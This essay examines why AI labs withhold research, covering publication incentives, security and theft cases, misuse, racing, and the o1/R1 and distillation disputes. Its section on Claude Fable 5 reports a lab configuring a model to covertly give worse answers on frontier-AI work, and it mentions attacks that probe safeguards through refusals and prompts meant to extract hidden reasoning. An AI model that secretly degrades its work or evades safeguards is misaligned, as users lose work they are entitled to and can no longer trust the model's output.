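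The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably made labs lose more than they gained by publishing. Before then, language models earned little money directly. If Google published a finding that also helped Facebook filter posts, Google lost few customers. After ChatGPT, the labs began selling the models themselves and competing for the same customers. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes the danger for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models that rivals then copy cheaply through distillation (training a model on another's outputs). The value of staying ahead has also grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026 and reported that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Labs this rich can also attract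 researchers with money and computing power, which makes the freedom to publish less important for recruitment.

The same reasoning explains why labs delay some papers instead of suppressing them. If waiting six months reduces the loss from giving up a lead from 4 to 0.5, and the paper still brings a recruitment benefit of 1, the lab gains by publishing late. The delays that Google reportedly imposes on some papers fit this pattern. Labs also have less to lose by publishing safety research than by publishing a recipe for a better model, which fits Anthropic's 2024 policy of publishing safety research and withholding such recipes.

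If c is high enough, the dilemma disappears because both labs do better under mutual secrecy than under mutual publication. With a cost of 8 and the other numbers as in the first version, mutual publication gives each lab 9 and mutual secrecy gives each 10, so an agreement to share would make both worse off. This is most likely when each lab can gain customers only by taking them from the other. The public could still lose a lot from the secrecy, because the payoffs leave out universities, start-ups and everyone else who would have used the findings.

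The game also leaves out much else, including that real labs make this choice repeatedly, which can support openness. Suppose each lab publishes until the other hides something, and then hides its own findings from then on. A lab that breaks the arrangement gets 16 once and 10 in each later round, instead of 13 every round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, staying open is at least as good as hiding when d is at least one half. Hiding is hard to detect, though, because a lab can read what its rival published but can't see what the rival left out. A lab could publish its minor findings, hide the best one and still appear fully cooperative.

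Sharing research is even harder to sustain when there are more labs. Anyone can read a published paper, so labs can't withhold their work from one that doesn't share without also withholding it from those that do. Labs that are behind also have less of a lead to protect and more need to build a reputation, which might be part of why DeepSeek describes its models and computing power more fully than OpenAI does.

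The risk of losing staff over secrecy also depends on what other labs do. Some researchers care about publishing for its own sake and would leave a secretive lab, but they can do so only if a more open lab is hiring. Each lab that becomes secretive therefore makes it a little easier for the next to do the same.

### Claude Fable 5 and mixed motives

Labs rarely say they are withholding something purely for commercial reasons, and a dispute at Anthropic in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate commercial motives from safety ones. The dispute was over help from a model rather than publication of a finding. A model that is good at machine-learning engineering speeds up anyone who uses it, including rivals, so a lab that keeps its methods secret also has a reason to restrict this help.

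Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June. It had built-in classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. If a request involved hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice.

Anthropic treated frontier model development differently, as it explained in a short passage of a 319-page system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). If a user asked for help with work such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would covertly make the answer worse. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer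 than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement listed only the other restrictions, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong essay.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for the limits. The company worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and said technical limits would avoid helping those most willing to break the ban.

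Anthropic concealed the limits for a more practical reason. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower, with few false alarms, and would allow an earlier release. This is plausible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that some automated attacks send many versions of a prompt and use each refusal as a clue, and that a slightly worse answer gives them much less information. But the essay also asks why, if concealment works so well, Anthropic didn't use it against hackers, who seem more dangerous than people training language models.

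Much of the anger was about the concealment. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Critics worried this would ruin academic benchmarks, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Users couldn't report false alarms they didn't know about, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding and fixing them. Safety research was at risk too, because much of it involves training and modifying language models. The LessWrong essay's author had asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits.

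Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding everyone else back, which would advance the frontier and widen Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted him and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who said the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, by a former member of the Google Brain team, added that Anthropic had benefited from open research, including the Transformer paper.

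*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, defended the restriction but called the concealment a serious mistake. It argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, probably both commercial and safety-related, not to help others build frontier models.

The design of the limits fits the commercial reason better than the narrower safety one. Anthropic said it was concerned about developers with weak safeguards, but the classifiers screen requests by subject, so they would affect careful labs as much as careless ones. For biology, Anthropic was setting up a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access. A similar programme for AI developers with good safeguards would have matched its stated concern more closely. One heading in the system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards".

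The broader worry about speeding up AI development would justify limits on everyone, but then Howard's objection applies, since Anthropic kept using its own models for this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, in effect answers the objection by arguing that the company's AI development passes a cost-benefit test for society because it keeps Anthropic in a position to do useful things. For someone who accepts this, protecting Anthropic's lead is itself a safety measure. Safety and commercial motives then lead to the same policy, and outsiders can't tell from the policy which mattered more.

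The day after the release, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible but kept it in place. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said, and apologised. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answered flagged requests and the user got a notice. In the developer interface, Anthropic blocked flagged requests and gave a reason. It warned that users might see more false alarms as it adjusted the classifiers. It also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez national security as a further reason for the limits, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips.

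The restriction was still in force in November 2026. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, lists "frontier_llm" as a category of refusal, alongside hacking and biology. It explains the hacking and biology categories by the harm a request could enable, but for "frontier_llm" it gives only the commercial reason that Anthropic's terms restrict help with competing models. The page acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output, and says it does so to discourage large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards.

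## Security and misuse reasons for secrecy

People who defend secrecy on security grounds make three arguments. Some say that a country will lose its lead in AI if foreign rivals can see its labs' methods. Others say that published research helps people who want to misuse AI more than it helps those trying to stop them. Still others worry that openness brings competitors closer together, until none can slow down for safety without falling behind. These arguments justify keeping different things secret from different people, and even together they don't cover everything labs now withhold.

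### National advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the national security case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He argued that algorithmic insights would soon matter more than having 10 or 100 times as much computing power, that China could easily steal these insights, and that American labs should guard them as closely as weapons designs.

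Better algorithms are valuable because they let a lab reach the same performance with less computing power. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the compute language models needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain each year. Aschenbrenner assumed almost the same rate.

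If progress continues at this rate, each year of lead in algorithms is equivalent to about three times as much computing power, so a two-year lead is worth about nine times as much and a four-year lead about 81 times. Aschenbrenner was therefore assuming a lead of about two to four years when he estimated that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. He also guessed that US export controls on AI chips raised China's computing costs about threefold. On these numbers, leaking one year of algorithmic progress would cancel out the controls.

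The threefold figure in this estimate is an average for the whole field, mostly from years when labs published much of what they found, so it shows how much algorithms matter but not how much of the progress a single lab could keep to itself. A lead is worth this much only if rivals don't make the same discoveries independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to show how good algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, but DeepSeek developed at least some of those algorithms itself. Four years would also be a very long lead in this field.

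Stolen insights are also harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to train a model, or a buyer who has them. But insights can stay useful for longer. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that stole the technique before its inventors published it could have made every model it trained afterwards more useful.

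Insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in more places. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training method may exist in code, a design document, a chat message and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights are also simple enough to explain in a conversation. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop of 20 experts said the idea behind the Transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They considered human sources the most serious threat, such as employees who are bribed, planted or just talkative.

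Outsiders can work out some insights from a lab's product without spying. The RAND report's example is the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once a lab sells such a model, outsiders know that the approach works, and security can protect only the details.

Strict security might slow research too much to be worthwhile, even if theft is a real danger. Aschenbrenner replied that the country is better off with progress at 90% of full speed and the results kept secret than with full-speed progress and everything stolen. He saw this as a collective problem, because a lab that accepts the delay alone falls behind its competitors.

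But this compares perfect security with none. Suppose a lab currently leaks a share p of its advances, and that stricter security would reduce this to q while slowing research by a share s. The lab then protects more of its progress only if

(1 − s)(1 − q) > 1 − p

Aschenbrenner's example has s = 0.1, q = 0 and p = 1, which gives 0.9 with security and 0 without it. If security reduced leaks from 50% to 40% and slowed the lab equally, the values would be 0.54 and 0.50. If it reduced leaks only to 45%, the lab would be slightly worse off with security. Nobody outside the labs knows the real values, and the labs may not know them either.

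The national argument also doesn't explain why American labs hide their methods from each other. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, two American labs could share findings through a secure channel and both go faster. The main security objection is that each extra person who knows a secret could leak it.

### Theft and espionage cases

In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files mostly concerned Google's AI chips and data-centre software. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could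 build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to a passage of the indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted the material into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Aschenbrenner took this as a sign of how weak security was even at Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any AI lab.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a federal judge had thrown out part of the verdict. The judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that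 Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. In October the State Department nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including his company. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The OpenAI case is at a much earlier stage. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. Staff had found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone installed it. Executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans there. Security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several earlier dates, although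 he had no permission to attend meetings in it.

The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Prosecutors pointed out that he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer said the ticket was prepaid and called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026).

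The complaint against the engineer doesn't allege spying, although the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats" when the Justice Department announced the arrest. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that on 24 November a judge ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

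Ding's conviction is good evidence that an employee can take valuable material without much skill. Neither case has established that a foreign government stole an AI lab's methods. This is only weak evidence that such theft doesn't happen, because a competent intelligence agency would try to leave nothing for a court to examine.

### Silos inside the labs

If employees are the main weakness, the obvious defence is to limit what each of them knows. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or silos. He thought perhaps a few dozen people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. He cited quantitative trading firms as evidence that secrecy can work, because they keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal one in an hour's conversation.

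OpenAI has since moved in this direction. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had adopted "information tenting", in which only approved staff may know about a sensitive project. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, it told staff to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later gave people more selective access. It also reportedly kept more of its technology on computers isolated from outside networks. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, described the company as very secretive, with different permissions for different Slack workspaces.

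Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company limited how many people knew about each of its "compute multipliers", meaning tricks for training a model with less computing power.

The RAND report describes five levels of security that a lab could adopt, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the lab divides its research | Effect on staff |
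|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | No special divisions | Very little |
| 2 | A skilled hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Little |
| 3 | A criminal group with $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with access lists and code words | No personal devices for research, more monitoring |
| 4 | A normal operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about $10 million | Encryption separates the compartments | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of social media posts |
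| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Nobody works in more than one of the most secret compartments | No remote work, travel restrictions, on-site housing |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier labs can probably start on the first three levels now, and may already meet much of the first two. At the top two levels, a lab would work more like a secret military programme and might need the government's help. Working this way would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often have to combine ideas from several areas. The experts whom RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether they were worth the cost. The report leaves that judgement to the labs and takes no position on which insights should be secret.

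AI can also undermine silos. A coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase may show an engineer material from a project that the engineer isn't allowed to know about. To prevent this, the lab has to restrict the assistant's access too, which makes it less useful.

### The Manhattan Project

Supporters of secrecy in AI often cite the physicists who worked on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. Their experience supports some secrecy, but it also shows how damaging silos can be.

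In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their fission results in case German scientists used them to build a bomb. Many refused. Edward Teller recalled Niels Bohr insisting that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics" (Aschenbrenner, citing Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb). In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team published evidence in April 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible. The paper helped prompt German physicists to alert their government.

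Szilard had more success in 1940, when he asked Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. The measurement showed that graphite might work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. That year American physicists also set up a committee to which journals could send sensitive papers. Authors could agree to delay publication, and some papers appeared after the war with their original submission dates, so the authors still got credit for being first.

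In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe mismeasured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner argues that Fermi's paper would have exposed the mistake had it been published, and that the wrong choice of moderator "ultimately doomed" the German effort.

This probably gives secrecy too much credit. Historians including Mark Walker later wrote that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had realised that impurities could explain the poor result, and that army officials decided that making pure enough graphite would cost too much. Germany also committed far less money and labour than the United States did. The lack of publications was also a clue to other countries. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, concluded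 that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

The later dispute was over how much the project's own scientists should know. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, thought the bomb's designers needed to discuss the whole problem. The physicist Edward Condon resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy in 1943 after a few weeks, largely over Groves's restrictions. Groves reluctantly accepted a compromise that let scientists at Los Alamos talk fairly freely among themselves and attend a weekly colloquium, but gave them much less contact with the project's other sites.

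Restrictions on sharing information between the sites created a safety problem at Oak Ridge, the plant in Tennessee that enriched uranium. Richard Feynman later recalled that workers there were storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them how it behaved in water. The plant became safer only after Los Alamos got permission to explain the physics. Feynman also described a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who did calculations without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb. They had also improved their methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling them. Szilard told Congress in 1945 that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months, though he was a long-standing critic of Groves.

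Groves's fears were also justified. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied its design. Tighter silos might have limited what Fuchs knew, but he worked on the theory of the bomb and needed much of the information for his job.

The closest equivalent in AI would be several labs sharing their methods inside a single security barrier. Instead, the labs have built a separate barrier around each company and are now adding internal barriers.

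### Misuse

Concern about misuse has different implications, because the people to keep out may be criminals or terrorists who have no research lab. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and publishes the flaw once the maker has had time to fix it. Critics of OpenAI's delay also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

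Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analysed whether this reasoning carries over to AI. They first considered how much a paper helps attackers. It adds little if attackers would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from each other, or if they can't understand it or lack the resources to use it. The attackers who benefit most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the research but not to produce it.

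The risk of misuse also depends on what is published. A scientific idea mainly helps capable groups that could almost have found it themselves, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and model weights help people who couldn't afford the training run.

The same considerations apply to defenders, but a paper can protect people only if a defence exists and enough people adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe compared several fields on this point.

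| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | Is it easy to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, a software patch | Yes, often by automatic update |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Yes, a different lock system | No, someone has to replace the locks |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes, a vaccine or treatment | Depends on the disease |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | No adequate one | Does not apply |
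| How to clone a person's voice | Only partial ones | No, people are used to trusting voices |

They argued that AI misuse often resembles voice cloning more than a software flaw. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. They exploited the useful habit of recognising people by their voices, so there was no faulty code to repair. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When GROVER's developers removed the fake news articles by their model that their detector caught, the detector did worse on the rest until they retrained it.

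Defenders may also gain less from publication than attackers do. The main defender against fake posts on Facebook, for example, was the company, which employed many AI researchers and could have discovered the methods itself. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They left out accidents and the ordinary benefits of publishing, so a paper that is bad for security could still be worth publishing.

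One objection to secrecy is that it achieves nothing if somebody else is about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that researchers should ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is reasonable if the field can coordinate. But if some groups will publish whatever the others do, as Joliot-Curie's team did, a lab that stays silent loses the benefits of publishing without preventing much misuse.

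The paper is also from 2020, and its main AI examples are fake text and voices. Applying its framework to the dangers that worry labs most now leads to different conclusions. If a model can find flaws in software, defenders can use it to patch them first, which is close to the case where disclosure works best. But a defence against a pathogen made with a model's help may take years to develop, or may not exist.

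A criminal usually needs a capable model, not the method that produced it. A lab can publish how it filtered its training data and still keep the weights private and block dangerous requests. The misuse argument for secrecy is therefore stronger for weights than for most training methods. The exceptions are cheap techniques that can be applied to models anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods used after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, because a small team could use them to make a public model more capable without paying for a full training run.

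A more recent proposal, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), recommends testing a model's risks and safeguards to decide how openly to release it, instead of treating openness as good or bad in general. This would let a lab restrict a model that poses biological risks without also hiding its work on unrelated topics such as faster image recognition.

### Racing

A lab could worry about openness even if nobody stole or misused anything. Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead and the leader will have less time to be careful.

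Bostrom gave the example of a developer that needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its system is finished. If its lead is a year, it can stop and do the work. If its lead is one month, a less careful rival may overtake it. The leader faces the same problem if a safe version of its system is much slower than an unsafe one. The number of rivals matters as well, since it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. If each has a 90% chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is careless is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three rivals and 65% with ten. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

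The weakest assumption is that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. A lab with a lead can afford to slow down, but under commercial pressure it might use the time to extend its lead instead. Aschenbrenner made a similar assumption about countries. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make very advanced AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave almost no time.

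Hidden progress can also make a race worse if a lab wrongly believes that its rival is about to overtake it. But in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could gain speed by skimping on safety, and found that the danger increased when the teams knew more about each other's capabilities. In the model, a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks than one that is unsure.

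In 2017, Bostrom didn't think openness was harmful overall. In the short term, he expected it to spread useful techniques at little cost, with mostly good results. He was less sure about the medium term, because companies might invest less in research, for the reason Arrow gave, but would also repeat less of each other's work. He thought openness would probably speed up AI somewhat, leaving less time to prepare, but he considered this less important than how openness would affect the race.

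Bostrom also found long-term effects that favour openness. Outside researchers, who may be less biased than developers, can work on safety only if they know enough about the systems. He suggested that developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they get less feedback about safety. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. And if developers expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to rush.

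The case for secrecy also depends on how close advanced AI is. If it is still far off, a method published now will probably have spread by the time the race becomes dangerous, so hiding it achieves little. A lab could therefore start open and become secretive later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But Bostrom pointed out that if a lab can reverse its openness, rivals and the public can't treat that openness as a promise to share the benefits.

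His case for secrecy was mainly about algorithms and source code. He thought that publishing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally favoured openness about a lab's goals and governance. He was more cautious about revealing capabilities, because doing so might intensify the race, though it could also help society prepare. His reasoning would give a lab grounds to hide a better training method, but much weaker grounds to hide how it tests for risks, or to block a paper about a weakness in a competitor's product, as DeepMind reportedly did.

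## How long a lab's secrets last

Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy assumed that American labs could be two to four years ahead in their methods. At the rate of progress he expected, a four-month lead would help only as much as having about 1.5 times the computing power. People who think secrecy is pointless assume instead that rivals will soon learn everything anyway. Most estimates of how long a lead lasts fall between two and ten months, but they measure different things.

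### How secrets get out

Researchers who change jobs take everything they remember with them, and California, where most of the American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Pay affects where they go. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore probably spread secrets faster among American labs than to China.

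Secrets also spread through gossip among researchers. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a 2026 post from the safety group Redwood Research, Buck writes that he often hears good gossip about one lab from friends at another, and that people sometimes tell him what seem to be important commercial secrets. But gossip is incomplete. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other labs already knew about one of its most valuable methods, using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

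A paper can save a rival money even if it leaves out the code. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included the main training settings, and EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, reused them because it couldn't afford to search for its own. The settings would probably have saved a lab copying GPT-3 at full size about 8% of its computing bill, or $440,000, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

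Sometimes a rival only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. GPT-3 may have had a similar effect on Google and DeepMind, bringing forward their work on larger language models by, at a rough guess, six months.

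Other labs may also have found the secret already. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. Buck writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before the paper came out. If so, universities and smaller companies learned more from the paper than DeepMind's closest competitors did.

Distillation trains one model on the output of another. A lab can use it to catch up with a rival on a benchmark without learning how the rival made its model. DeepSeek used output from its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%.

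### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

R1 was a response to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The two make a good case study because outsiders know roughly when OpenAI had the idea working, when it released a product, and when a rival published a method that achieved similar results.

By November 2023, OpenAI had Q*, an early version of o1, and Buck estimates that it kept the advance secret for ten months. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI explained that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems before answering, and that the model improved with more training and with more time to work on each answer. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of computing power. It also showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Rivals who paid for o1 therefore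 got its answers without the raw reasoning, which would have been the most useful part to copy.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method.

DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and the program gave each answer i a reward rᵢ. DeepSeek then calculated how much better or worse the answer was than the rest of its group:

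Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. The method needs no second large model to estimate how good each answer should be.

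Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0% without any human examples of reasoning, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 on other subjects, retrained the original model on all of them, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The paper also described two approaches DeepSeek had tried and given up on, which labs rarely do. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code.

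R1 roughly matched the full version of o1 on AIME (79.8% against 79.2%) and was a little worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%). Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative.

People still disagree about how much DeepSeek took from OpenAI. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, alleged that DeepSeek built R1 through a distillation attack, and pointed out that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text.

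DeepSeek's account seems mostly right about the method. It had published the group-scoring algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. Within a week of R1's release, a Berkeley team used the method to reproduce the basic effect in a small model that learned a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing power. DeepSeek could still have trained on some of OpenAI's answers too, but o1 probably helped it most by showing that the approach was worth the effort.

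How long the secret lasted depends on which events mark its start and end. R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview and about 14 months after Q*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested R1 and o1-preview on a wider set of benchmarks and found that DeepSeek closed the gap only with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. OpenAI therefore gained more time from internal secrecy before release than from hiding the details afterwards, at least if R1's release marks the end of the secret.

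### The distillation dispute

American labs now argue that Chinese competitors keep up largely by distilling American models. In February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and had found new ways to disguise its distillation, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In some prompts, the labs reportedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind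 a finished answer, which would partly get around a lab's decision to hide its model's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The alleged volume of distillation has since grown. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). That month three American agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation and described it as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (quoted by CyberScoop). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a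 large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba hadn't answered the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper reported the June accusation. China's commerce ministry did respond to the agencies. It called their claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, wrote that the agencies had published no evidence. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm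 lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

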